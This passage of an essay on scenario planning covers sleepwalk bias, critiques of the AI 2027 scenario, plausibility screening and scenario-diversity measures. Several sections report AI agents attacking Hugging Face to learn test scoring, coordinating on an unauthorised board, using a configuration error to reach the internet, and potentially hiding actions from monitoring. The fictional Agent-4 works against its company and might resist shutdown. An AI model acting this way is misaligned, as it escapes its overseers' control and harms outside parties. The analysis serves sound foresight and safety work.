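The short essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) introduced the term "sleepwalk bias". Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and predictions of environmental disasters, resource shortages, and computer failures at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity, and that the predictions failed to allow for this.

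The essay gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning looks too pessimistic if readers take it as a prediction. Speakers also have a motive to blur the two. Everyone knows that some action will follow, so "disaster will come if nobody acts" alarms people less than "disaster will come".

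Malthus may be an example of this confusion. One commenter on the essay lists Malthus's prediction of famine among the disasters that people saw coming and avoided. Another replies that Malthus expected food to run out only if the population grew without limit, which he said did not have to happen.

Schubert treats the bias as one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons may outweigh. People who study threats to humanity's survival may have already corrected for it, or even overcorrected. Schubert also warns that an optimistic prediction can defeat itself if it leads people to relax.

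Other comments contain counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month of crisis before the First World War and still failed to prevent it. The Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to load the lifeboats and did not fill them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders trusted the authorities to prevent a crash. Schubert answers that the claim is about how often people sleepwalk compared with how often others expect them to. A disaster that nobody stopped therefore counts against the claim only if people had wrongly expected somebody to stop it.

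The lack of a representative sample is a more serious problem. To measure the bias, someone would have to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out, then record whether each allowed for a response, whether one came and whether it changed the outcome. It is especially hard to tell whether a response changed the outcome. One commenter argues that the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union isn't an example of people avoiding a nuclear war they saw coming, because the collapse surprised nearly everyone. Without a measure of the bias, a judge can't correct a gloomy scenario by a standard amount.

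Schubert's list of conditions is more useful for this purpose. Sleepwalking is more likely if:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react;
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it;
- they can observe it, but more immediate concerns seem more important, especially to voters;
- conflicts stand in the way, or each party waits for others to bear the cost;
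- the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guesses that people do not distinguish enough between cases where these conditions hold and cases where they do not. If so, they sometimes underestimate sleepwalking as well.

### Stating whether a scenario assumes a response

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* builds on Schubert's essay and recommends conditional predictions, with one figure for a world that does not respond and another for a world that does. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a major AI failure at 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act, and thinks there is a 75% chance that they will act. The overall prediction is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The 60% warning is twice as high, although both figures come from the same beliefs.

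Publishing a forecast may change what governments do. One reader of the article replies that a forecaster can usually allow for this. For example, if publishing a probability p lowers the true probability to 0.6 − p/2, a forecast of 40% is still correct after publication, because 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4.

Scenario writers can likewise say whether an exploratory scenario assumes that people and institutions respond, as RIVM does for its trend scenario. A scenario without a response is less useful for testing a plan, because the response may itself harm the plan. For example, a company that prepares only for AI failures may be unprepared for a ban that follows them.

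### Who reacts in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds systems that turn against it. Arizona State University's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) calls the scenario a "plausible warning". The AI Futures Project goes further, calling the pace of AI progress in 2027 "roughly our median guess" and saying it based the ending in which the race continues on what seemed most plausible to it, so it is fair to check this ending for sleepwalk bias.

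| Month in 2027 | Warning | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tests suggest that Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest system, could survive and copy itself outside the company. | OpenBrain does not release it, but keeps using it for research. |
| February | China steals Agent-2. | The President holds off on nationalising OpenBrain, tightens security and authorises cyberattacks. |
| July | Evaluators find that a later system could help amateurs design a bioweapon. Rival firms ask for regulation. | OpenBrain releases the system, and the President does not let regulation slow the company. |
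| August | Officials realise that AI systems now dominate AI research. | They restrict chip exports, plan for an emergency shutdown and turn down Chinese approaches about a treaty. |
| September and October | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. | Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a new oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
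| November | China offers large concessions for a pause. | The President continues the race. |

The people in the scenario react to nearly every warning, so they aren't sleepwalking, but few of their reactions slow OpenBrain down. The scenario's reasons for this match most of Schubert's conditions: progress is extremely fast, only a small circle knows about the newest systems, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and OpenBrain can't reliably check what its systems are aiming for. Public attention is the exception, because 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak.

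The leak comes in October, and the scenario describes December as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. Congress would struggle to pass a contested law in that time, so its failure to do so is believable. The President or the committee could act much faster, and the outcome depends mainly on them. If one committee member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. The scenario evidently treats the decision as open, since it also has an ending in which OpenBrain slows down.

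The change in public mood after the vote is harder to accept. The backlash in October is massive, yet by the end of December people are optimistic and politics is friendlier. The scenario attributes this to a booming economy, attractive new products, the absence of visible disasters and skilful lobbying by Agent-5, the next system. These might well calm the public eventually, but two months is very short when 60% of people disapproved of OpenBrain in July. It would be more plausible if Congress stayed hostile and OpenBrain had to find ways around it.

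### Too passive, or not passive enough

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the AI Futures Project had underestimated public discontent with AI systems that can hack on their own. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the project replied that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll in 2027, partly because the most frightening capabilities would stay secret. It added that the poll's results are hard to shift, and that climate change had scored 1% the month before.

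The polling so far supports them. In Gallup's figures for 2026, about 1% name "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's most important problem, although this category is not the same as AI. But the poll is a poor guide to what governments will do, because they often regulate matters that few voters put first. The 4% is consistent with the scenario's own 20% only if it refers to the months before the leak.

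Anton Leicht, another critic, expects that as AI becomes more important, a backlash will slow it down. The writers agree this effect is real, but in their scenario most development happens in private. Leicht counters that companies have to deploy AI successfully to keep attracting investment and political support. The writers think private demonstrations will satisfy investors for the year or so that the fastest progress takes.

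That reply depends heavily on speed. AI 2027 says its events could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly. The changes it describes in 2027 would then take five years, long enough for at least one presidential election and two congressional elections. Secret demonstrations and a distracted public could hardly explain five years of inaction, so a slower version would need a new account of how people react.

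A third critic, Yitzi, wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all delay AI. The writers answer that they left out each shock because it is unlikely on its own, but that at least one will probably happen. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

A writer who leaves out every reaction with a chance below 50% may produce a story with no serious reaction, even though at least one is likely. Max Harms calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth" in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He says that events such as firm regulation can slow progress by more than others can speed it up. Leaving out such reactions is tolerable in a single story that aims to be the most likely one, but a set should include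 at least one scenario in which a reaction disrupts the trend.

Harms also thinks people in the scenario are too alert to AI. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, Harms expects that the public won't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced systems, and that AI companies will be more popular than in the scenario. Informed critics therefore disagree about whether the scenario makes people too alert or not alert enough.

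Reactions can be technical as well as political. In the ending where the race continues, an AI system kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that air filtering, ultraviolet light and passive testing, which are already in development, would make such a "clean victory" much less realistic. This is a good objection to a scenario in which the rest of the world stands still while AI advances, but it depends on somebody paying for the equipment and installing it in time.

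The three projections in appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* differ only in the speed of AI progress, while regulation and society's response affect what happens within each. This makes it easy to compare speeds, but a company can't use the projections alone to compare weak and strict regulation. In one branch of Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, open AI systems fuel cyberattacks, and the resulting loss of trust leads to a backlash.

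A scenario's readers may also react to it in ways its writers did not want. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* says that many people took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and mentions an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. A warning about an unsafe race could therefore encourage some readers to race harder.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

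Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). The pause had lasted 11 days (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, The Tribune).

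Anthropic, a competitor, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its head, Dario Amodei, then called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Illinois' audit law were also responses, though only the law is binding.

There is also evidence on the other side. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. That month, CBS News quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

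In these cases, companies reacted within days or weeks to failures of their own that they could decide to stop, while the federal government mostly accepted promises. AI 2027 therefore looks somewhat too pessimistic about whether a company would stop at all, and more accurate about the government. But the pauses were short. OpenAI's lasted eleven days, which would have used up less than a fifth of OpenBrain's two-month lead. It is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for long enough to lose its lead, and Anthropic's dropped pledge is evidence against it.

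A reaction may also fail to solve the problem. OpenAI's September incident came after the pause in August. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses, according to The Straits Times. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

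### The actor table

To check a scenario for missing reactions, the judge can list everyone who could change its outcome and fill in six columns: the actor, what it sees and when, what it can do, its incentive, the delay and the effect. An actor can prevent an outcome only if its reaction takes effect before the outcome becomes irreversible:

date of the warning + time to decide + time to take effect < date of no return

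The incentive column should include reasons for doing nothing. *The current bottleneck is political will*, for instance, argues that nobody prioritises a problem they expect to arrive after they leave office. The kind of warning also matters, because it determines who is alarmed first. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. The incidents of 2026 fit that expectation.

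In the Worst scenario, control fails at scale but governments adopt few binding rules. It has no storyline yet, so suppose the writer adds three events. In November 2028, tests at a leading firm show that its systems can evade monitoring. In March 2029, an AI failure stops card payments across Europe for a week. In February 2030, larger failures hit hospitals and electricity suppliers. These events and the delays in the table are invented.

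| Actor | What it sees and when | What it can do | Incentive | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firms | Failed tests, November 2028 | Pause, repair, restrict access | Avoid blame, but keep the lead | Days to weeks | Fewer failures for a time |
| Banks and hospitals | Card outage, March 2029 | Switch systems off, bring back staff | Avoid losses, but AI is cheaper | Weeks to months | Less damage in 2030 |
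| Voters and the press | Card outage, March 2029 | Protest, boycott, vote | Anger, until other news takes over | Days; longer for elections | Pressure on governments |
| National governments | Outage in March 2029, its cause in June | Issue emergency orders, pass laws | Win votes, but keep up with other states | Weeks for orders, 18 months for laws | Binding rules by December 2030 |
| Rival states | Card outage, March 2029 | Negotiate limits or race ahead | Safety, but also advantage | Years | No treaty by 2030 |

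The row for national governments contradicts the scenario. Emergency orders could be in force by the summer of 2029, and laws by December 2030, yet Worst still has few binding rules at the end of 2030. The writer has to change the level of regulation in Worst or explain what stops both the orders and the laws. Perhaps investigators cannot agree on the cause, and no minister wants to ban the wrong thing. The firms blame ordinary software, and only they can read the records that hold the evidence. The writer would need to support this explanation, for example with past investigations that ended without a clear finding.

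Governments might also respond with voluntary measures, as the White House did in 2026. A voluntary accord still counts as "little that binds", which weakens the case for the −3 that a rater gave to failed control combined with inactive governments. But the 2026 incidents were far smaller than failures that shut down hospitals, so they don't justify a positive rating.

Reactions can also change other parts of the scenario. A long pause by the leading firms would conflict with the accelerating progress in Worst, but two 11-day pauses would not, since they take up only 6% of a year. If banks and hospitals bring back staff after the first outage, the writer has to explain why the failures of February 2030 still do so much damage.

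### Rescues that come too easily

The opposite mistake is to assume that the right people will notice the danger in time and know what to do. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes its author's earlier assumption that "we'd figure it out" after some warning, which the author has come to doubt. People can recognize a problem and still lack the means to solve it. On the Titanic, everyone eventually knew that the ship was sinking, but there were too few lifeboats.

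The slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is working against the company and shuts it down, has drawn a similar objection. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, would not notice the investigation and resist. In its response to critics, the AI Futures Project replied that Agent-4 may be much better at AI research than at company politics, that the committee could decide without Agent-4 observing it, and that trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. These explanations are possible, but they make the shutdown depend on several favourable circumstances. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), departs from the slowdown ending on this point. If a scenario contains AI systems that can plan against their owners, the actor table needs a row for them too.

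The Best scenario needs the same scrutiny as Worst. It combines accelerating progress with reliable control and national rules. Suppose its writer attributes the reliable control to strict safety laws that follow a small accident in June 2027. If the laws take 18 months, they come into force in December 2028. If the regulator then needs a year to hire and train inspectors, it can enforce them from December 2029, a year before the scenario ends. But by then the firms are using much more advanced systems than the one that caused the accident. The writer has to show that the inspectors can test these systems and that the firms can fix the faults the inspectors find.

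Halving and doubling the delays shows how much each scenario depends on them. In Best, enforcement would begin in September 2028 or June 2032 instead of December 2029. In Worst, new laws would arrive in March 2030 or June 2032 instead of December 2030. With the longer delays, enforcement would come too late to rescue the situation in Best, and only the lack of emergency orders would still need explaining in Worst. Shorter delays make Best easier to defend and Worst harder. A set that contains both scenarios therefore needs to include a reason why the same governments act quickly after a small accident in Best but hardly at all after a large one in Worst.

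## Screening for plausibility without losing the surprises

After testing the scenarios one by one, the judge has to decide which of them to drop as not plausible enough. There is a serious objection to doing this screening at all:

1. People use scenarios to prepare for surprises.
2. An event surprises people because it seemed implausible to them beforehand.
3. A plausibility screen removes the scenarios that seem implausible.
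4. The screen therefore removes the scenarios that people need most.

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains that a risk analysis can only use what people know when they carry it out, and that the gap between this knowledge and what later proves relevant can lead to surprises. Anyone who screens scenarios faces the same gap.

The argument for screening is that without it, any scenario can enter the set, and the set's users stop believing it. A hospital board that reads about a long computer outage, the return of smallpox and an invasion from space will probably dismiss the whole report, including the plausible outage. In a set of four, each absurd scenario also takes the place of one that might have been useful.

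The objection also shows at most that some of the needed scenarios are among the rejected ones, because most implausible scenarios never happen. Some surprises are events that nobody had thought of, so there was no scenario for a screen to remove. How many needed scenarios are rejected depends on the screen. Panel members who vote on what they find believable will remove nearly everything that would surprise them, but if they ask for evidence they may keep a scenario that none of them expected, because there can be good grounds for something that sounds absurd.

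### Ridiculous ideas and surprise-free projections

In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, Dator half-jokingly offers a law: "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." Dator reasons that new technologies allow new behaviour and values, which seem impossible or obscene at first and normal later. The future that even professionals consider most likely is therefore often one of the least likely.

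Ridiculous ideas aren't always useful. Dator accepts that some ideas from futurists deserve ridicule, and says it is their job to make a ridiculous idea plausible by collecting evidence and working out how it might develop. This is an argument for screening an idea after somebody has worked on it, not when it first comes up.

Kahn and Wiener's *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) extended current trends and expectations into a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Despite the name, such a projection can still be unlikely. Theirs rested on thirteen long-term trends. If each had an independent 90% chance of continuing, the chance that all thirteen would continue was 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The trends were connected, so the true figure would differ.

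In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) call a surprise-free projection a heuristic device, useful for bringing out disagreements, and say they would not be surprised if things turned out differently. They discuss important surprises and turning points under a separate heading. Used this way, a surprise-free projection makes a good first scenario because readers can compare the others with it. The set becomes too narrow when the plausibility screen lets through only scenarios that closely resemble that projection.

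Startling forecasts also fail. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred areas in which they thought innovation would almost certainly occur by the end of the century. The list includes two-way pocket phones (in number 81) and home computers that communicate with the outside world, but also programmed dreams (number 87), human hibernation for months or years, and artificial moons to light up battlefields. Someone screening the list in 1967 by how strange each item sounded would have had little chance of keeping the right ones.

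Some unsurprising forecasts did no better. Kahn and Wiener expected East Germany still to exist in 2000, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000*, a review of their book. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalls that American planners predicted in 1935 that the population would reach 165 million by 1990. It had reached 190 million by 1965. The planners had warned that their figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but readers ignored the condition.

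Another speaker in that discussion, Daniel Moynihan, describes a case where evidence did separate a real danger from a false one. In 1961 more American men were out of work than at any time since the Great Depression, and many people feared that automation would eliminate jobs on a huge scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics saw no sign of this in its productivity figures at the time. The forecast was wrong, and Moynihan says the Bureau turned out to know more than the alarmists.

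### An experiment with the word "surprising"

The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, in which participants treated "plausible" much like "probable", mainly tested a way to make scenarios more surprising. They propose replacing the word "plausible" with "surprising" in one instruction of Intuitive Logics, the workshop method associated with Shell. In the standard version, a team chooses an issue, lists the forces that affect it, and groups them into diagrams of cause and effect, each of which leads to an outcome. The change comes in the fourth of eight stages, where the team normally gives each outcome two values that are extreme "yet still plausible". The team then picks the two most uncertain and important groups and writes four stories from their extremes, so the values chosen in the fourth stage limit how extreme the stories can be.

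They recruited 264 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were native English speakers with a degree or an equivalent qualification, and they were paid £3 for about twenty minutes. After a short training session, each participant studied two diagrams, one simple and one complex, about Covid-19 deaths in England and UK house prices. The researchers gave them the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the house price in August 2022. Some were asked for surprising values, others for plausible values and the rest for probable values.

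The main measure was the range between the high and low values. The table averages the results for the simple and complex diagrams, giving them equal weight.

| Word in the question | Low house price | High house price | Range | Range of monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £191,200 | £384,600 | £193,400 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £221,800 | £313,300 | £91,500 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £231,600 | £307,500 | £75,900 | 5,100 |

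For house prices, the range was twice as wide with "surprising" as with "plausible". The effects were fairly large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers) of 0.66 for "surprising" against "plausible" and 0.85 against "probable". For deaths, the same comparisons gave small effects, at 0.29 and 0.33. The complexity of the diagrams made no significant difference.

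The result for deaths is much weaker than it looks in the table. Participants who saw the word "surprising" with a simple diagram gave an average range of about 40,000, with a standard deviation of 124,000, so a few enormous answers must have pulled the average up. With a complex diagram, the range was slightly wider for "plausible" (10,739) than for "surprising" (10,120). The reported p-values match one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. In a two-tailed test, the p-value for the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would be about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

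"Plausible" and "probable" weren't quite interchangeable either. For house prices, "plausible" gave a somewhat wider range (d = 0.27), though this difference would also miss the significance threshold in a two-tailed test. It is still more accurate to say that the two words share a meaning, and this conclusion is somewhat more convincing coming from Derbyshire, who had defended scenario planning's use of plausibility over probability in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*.

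Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not experts and worked alone online, while real scenario teams meet for days and influence one another. A wide range also isn't necessarily useful. A participant who typed a bigger number without thinking did as well on this measure as one who had thought of a new cause.

The change also comes before any screening. If a team asks for surprising values in the fourth stage and a panel later asks whether the finished stories are plausible, the panel may remove the surprises that the new wording added. The panel should therefore ask about the grounds for each story, as the judge does when testing plausibility claim by claim.

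### What experts expected of AI

Progress in AI is a good test for screens because researchers have recorded many expert forecasts and can compare them with what happened. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A screen based on the median expert would have treated this result as four or five years too early.

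A reader's comment under the article makes the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five and 14% about two. The problems also change over time, and scores on later sets may be lower. But other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests in 2021 and again in the follow-up for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more.

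Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that overall they got it "just right". Tests of AI systems are also easier to score than changes in hospitals or governments, so forecasters' habit of underestimating test results is a poor reason to expect everything else to happen earlier than predicted.

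For screening, the spread of opinion matters more than the median. On the LiveCodeBench question, the top quarter of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected at least 60% by 2030. Screening by the median discards this disagreement. It is safer to drop a scenario only when nobody on the panel can give grounds for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports that framing, anchoring and the choice of respondents affect expert surveys, another reason not to treat a panel's average as the limit of what could happen.

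### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them.

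Whether scenarios from before 2026 contained "anything like" this depends on how closely they have to match. AI helping with cyberattacks and people losing control of AI were both standard subjects by then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey of forecasters that covered both. AI 2027 goes further, since in it Agent-2 could survive outside the company and Agent-4 works against it.

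AI 2027 would have been a closer match if it had described large numbers of agents attacking an uninvolved company for a reason as petty as a test score. Its early warning is a test result rather than an attack, and is dated January 2027, half a year after the real attack. Its rebellious system also has much larger aims. A less prominent set of scenarios may have come closer, though finding out would mean searching many of them. Still, AI 2027 seems to have warned readers about the type of danger, but not about the form it took or how soon it came.

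This partial match was still useful, because a company that had tested its plans against the scenario might have asked what it would do if somebody else's AI system got into its network. But hindsight makes it easy to judge too generously. Connell's students accepted far more odd pairs of events as plausible once they had explained them, and everybody can now explain this attack. To test a screen fairly, the judge would have to give it a description of the attack as if it were a proposal written in 2025, along with other proposals from that year that did not come true.

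### How to screen without losing the surprises

The most permissive approach is to screen only for contradiction. The judge drops a scenario if its parts cannot all be true and keeps everything else, however odd. This suits the start of a project, or a horizon of several decades, when nobody can say with much confidence what is impossible. But it removes very little. In the example set, the one pair rated −3 would exclude only six of the 54 combinations, so the judge needs another way to choose among the rest.

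A stricter method is to screen the mechanism instead of the outcome. Reviewers see the steps of the story without its ending and judge whether each could happen. For the Hugging Face attack, the judge would have asked whether agents can find flaws in software, whether they look for unintended ways to raise a score, and whether a supposedly closed test environment might have a gap. People would probably have accepted each step more readily than a headline about 700 agents attacking a company. The same method would have counted against the automation alarm of 1961, because machines that replace workers on a huge scale should show up in productivity figures. It works best when the scenarios are meant for testing plans and the judge can reach people who know the separate steps. However, it lets through only surprises whose causes somebody already understands.

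A team can also reserve a place for one scenario that fails the screen. The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015), a blog post on foresight, has a category for futures that people judge impossible or say will never happen, and calls it perhaps the most important of all. It cites Dator's law and Arthur C. Clarke's idea that the way to find the limits of the possible is to go past them. Reserving a place works for a group that has used scenarios before and won't mistake the odd one for carelessness. It also requires at least four scenarios, so that most of them are still well grounded.

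The reserved scenario should still be free of contradiction, and the team should choose it for how it would affect the plan, not for its strangeness. The report should label it clearly and give the set's coverage with and without it.

Sometimes the users know exactly what they could not survive. A bank, for example, may know that it would fail after ten days without card payments. The team can then start from that outcome and work backwards, as in backcasting, asking what would have to happen first. This stops the team from dismissing the outcome before anybody has looked for a cause, and the word "surprising" can help to set it far enough from the present. But people who spend an afternoon explaining an outcome may come to believe in it, so somebody who took no part should judge the explanation. If no plausible chain of events leads to the outcome, the team can record that and stop.

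A register of rejected scenarios is useful for organisations that revisit their scenarios every year or two. Whoever rejects a scenario records the reason, what evidence would justify reconsidering it, and when someone will review the decision. The entries below are invented and belong to the example set.

| Rejected scenario | Reason | What would reopen it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates and many organisations have the strongest systems | Few can pay for fast progress | A freely available system matches the best private one | In six months |
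| AI agents under test attack an outside company | Tests take place in closed environments | Any confirmed escape from such an environment | In six months |
| Progress stalls by 2028 | Investment and test scores are still rising | Two new generations of systems bring no clear gain | In a year |

When a team rejects a scenario, specifying what evidence would reopen it matters more than setting a review date. Suppose that in December 2025 a team rejected a scenario in which AI solves a third of the hard LiveCodeBench problems in 2026, because the median expert expected 14%. If the team had agreed to reconsider once any system passed 20%, GPT-5.2's result would have led it to do so almost at once. A team with only a yearly review might have kept planning around the 14% figure for months.

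A register is better than a general admission that something else might happen because it names particular outcomes, though only those that somebody proposed. Some risk assessments include a category called "other" for everything the assessors have not thought of, but Derbyshire and colleagues object that knowing there are unknown outcomes does not prevent anyone from being surprised by them. A register is hardly worth keeping for a single workshop, since nobody will be there to read it later.

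Someone also has to be responsible for bringing rejected scenarios up again. In the discussion in *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn complained that experts had predicted that Atoms for Peace, an American nuclear programme of the 1950s, would help nuclear weapons spread, but that the people promoting it never checked. A warning on file would not have changed this unless someone had the job of raising it again. A person who argued for keeping some of the rejected scenarios would be a sensible choice for that job.

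After a few years, the register also gives some evidence of whether the screen was too strict. It probably was if four of twenty rejected scenarios have had to be reopened. If none has, the screen may have been about right, or people may not have been checking the register.

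## Measuring how different the scenarios are from one another

Once screening has removed the weak scenarios, the judge first checks how much the rest differ from one another. The judge can get a fair idea by counting the levels behind each scenario and ignoring the wording of the story, which takes only a few minutes for a set of four.

### Three measures on the example set

The "levels covered" measure counts the levels that occur in at least one scenario. The AI example has 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 levels, and Steady, Best, Worst and Middle together use eight of them. The missing levels are A1 (progress stalls), C3 (international limits) and D2 (many organisations have the strongest systems).

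A missing level may be deliberate, so the judge should check the register of rejected scenarios. The register shows that the team considered and rejected A1. D2 appears there only in combination with accelerating progress, and C3 does not appear at all, so leaving D2 and C3 out of the set looks more like an oversight.

Pairs of levels covered is the number of pairs of levels from two different factors that occur together in at least one scenario. It matters because a plan might work under either fast progress or failures of control alone, but fail when they happen together. The example set covers 19 of the 45 possible pairs.

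Distance is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ. Steady and Best differ on the pace of progress and the government response, so their distance is 2. The full list is short:

| | Best | Worst | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best | | 2 | 2 |
| Worst | | | 3 |

The smallest distance between any two scenarios is 2, and the mean is 13/6, or about 2.17, out of a possible 4. Every pair matches on at least one factor, because a few firms have the strongest systems in all four scenarios.

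A set of only three scenarios can do better on most of these counts:

- A1 B2 C1 D2: progress stalls, control is patchy, governments adopt little that binds, and many organisations have the strongest systems.
- A2 B1 C3 D1: progress continues, control is reliable, there are international limits, and a few firms lead.
- A3 B3 C2 D1: progress accelerates, control fails at scale, there are national rules, and a few firms lead.

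| Set | Levels (of 11) | Pairs (of 45) | Lowest distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example set, four scenarios | 8 | 19 | 2 | 2.17 |
| Three-scenario set | 11 | 18 | 3 | 3.67 |

The three-scenario set covers every level and almost as many pairs as the four-scenario set, with one fewer story. It also avoids pairing B3 with C1, which the rater scored −3. But the two sets have only eight pairs in common, so replacing one with the other would lose some combinations. For example, the three-scenario set has no future like Best, in which progress accelerates and control stays reliable. Its scenarios would also have to go through the earlier checks, and the writer would have to explain why governments agree on international limits when control is reliable. The explanation may be that the limits make control reliable.

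A small set of scenarios normally covers a low share of the pairs. Each scenario here contains six pairs, so four scenarios cover at most 24 of the 45, or 53%. Covering all 45 takes at least nine scenarios, and nine are enough if they are well chosen. The minimum is nine because the pace of progress and the control of AI systems have nine pairings between them, and each scenario can contain only one. With ten factors of four levels each, there are 720 pairs, and four scenarios can cover at most 180, or 25%.

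Engineers who test self-driving cars use similar measures. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, discusses combinatorial coverage, which concerns how many combinations of conditions the tests include, and the distance between test scenarios. According to the review, distance is useful because similar scenarios probably reveal the same fault. Similar scenarios are also likely to reveal the same weakness in a plan. But engineers can run large numbers of tests in simulation, while a board will read perhaps four scenarios, so foresight teams have to choose combinations much more carefully.

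### Why one distance figure is not enough

The mean distance and the lowest distance are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose a team adds a fourth scenario to the three-scenario set by copying the one in which control fails at scale and changing only who has the strongest systems. The new scenario is A3 B3 C2 D2, and its distance from the one it copies is 1. The table compares this set, which contains near-twins, with a more balanced set of four: A1 B1 C1 D1, A2 B2 C2 D1, A1 B3 C3 D2 and A3 B2 C1 D2.

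| Set | Levels (of 11) | Pairs (of 45) | Lowest distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set with near-twins | 11 | 21 | 1 | 3.17 |
| Balanced set | 11 | 24 | 3 | 3.17 |

Both sets have a mean distance of 3.17, the highest possible for four scenarios with these factors, so the mean does not show that two scenarios in one set are nearly the same. The lowest distance does show this, but it does not measure coverage. By lowest distance, the set with near-twins ranks below the example set, whose lowest distance is 2, even though the set with near-twins covers three more levels and two more pairs.

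This problem also arises outside scenario work. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) examines popular measures of diversity and finds cases where they give a higher value to the set that people would call less diverse. Bottleneck, another name for the lowest distance, has this fault. The paper also examines whether a measure leads to diverse sets when a computer maximises it, which is a stricter test because the program will exploit any weakness in the measure.

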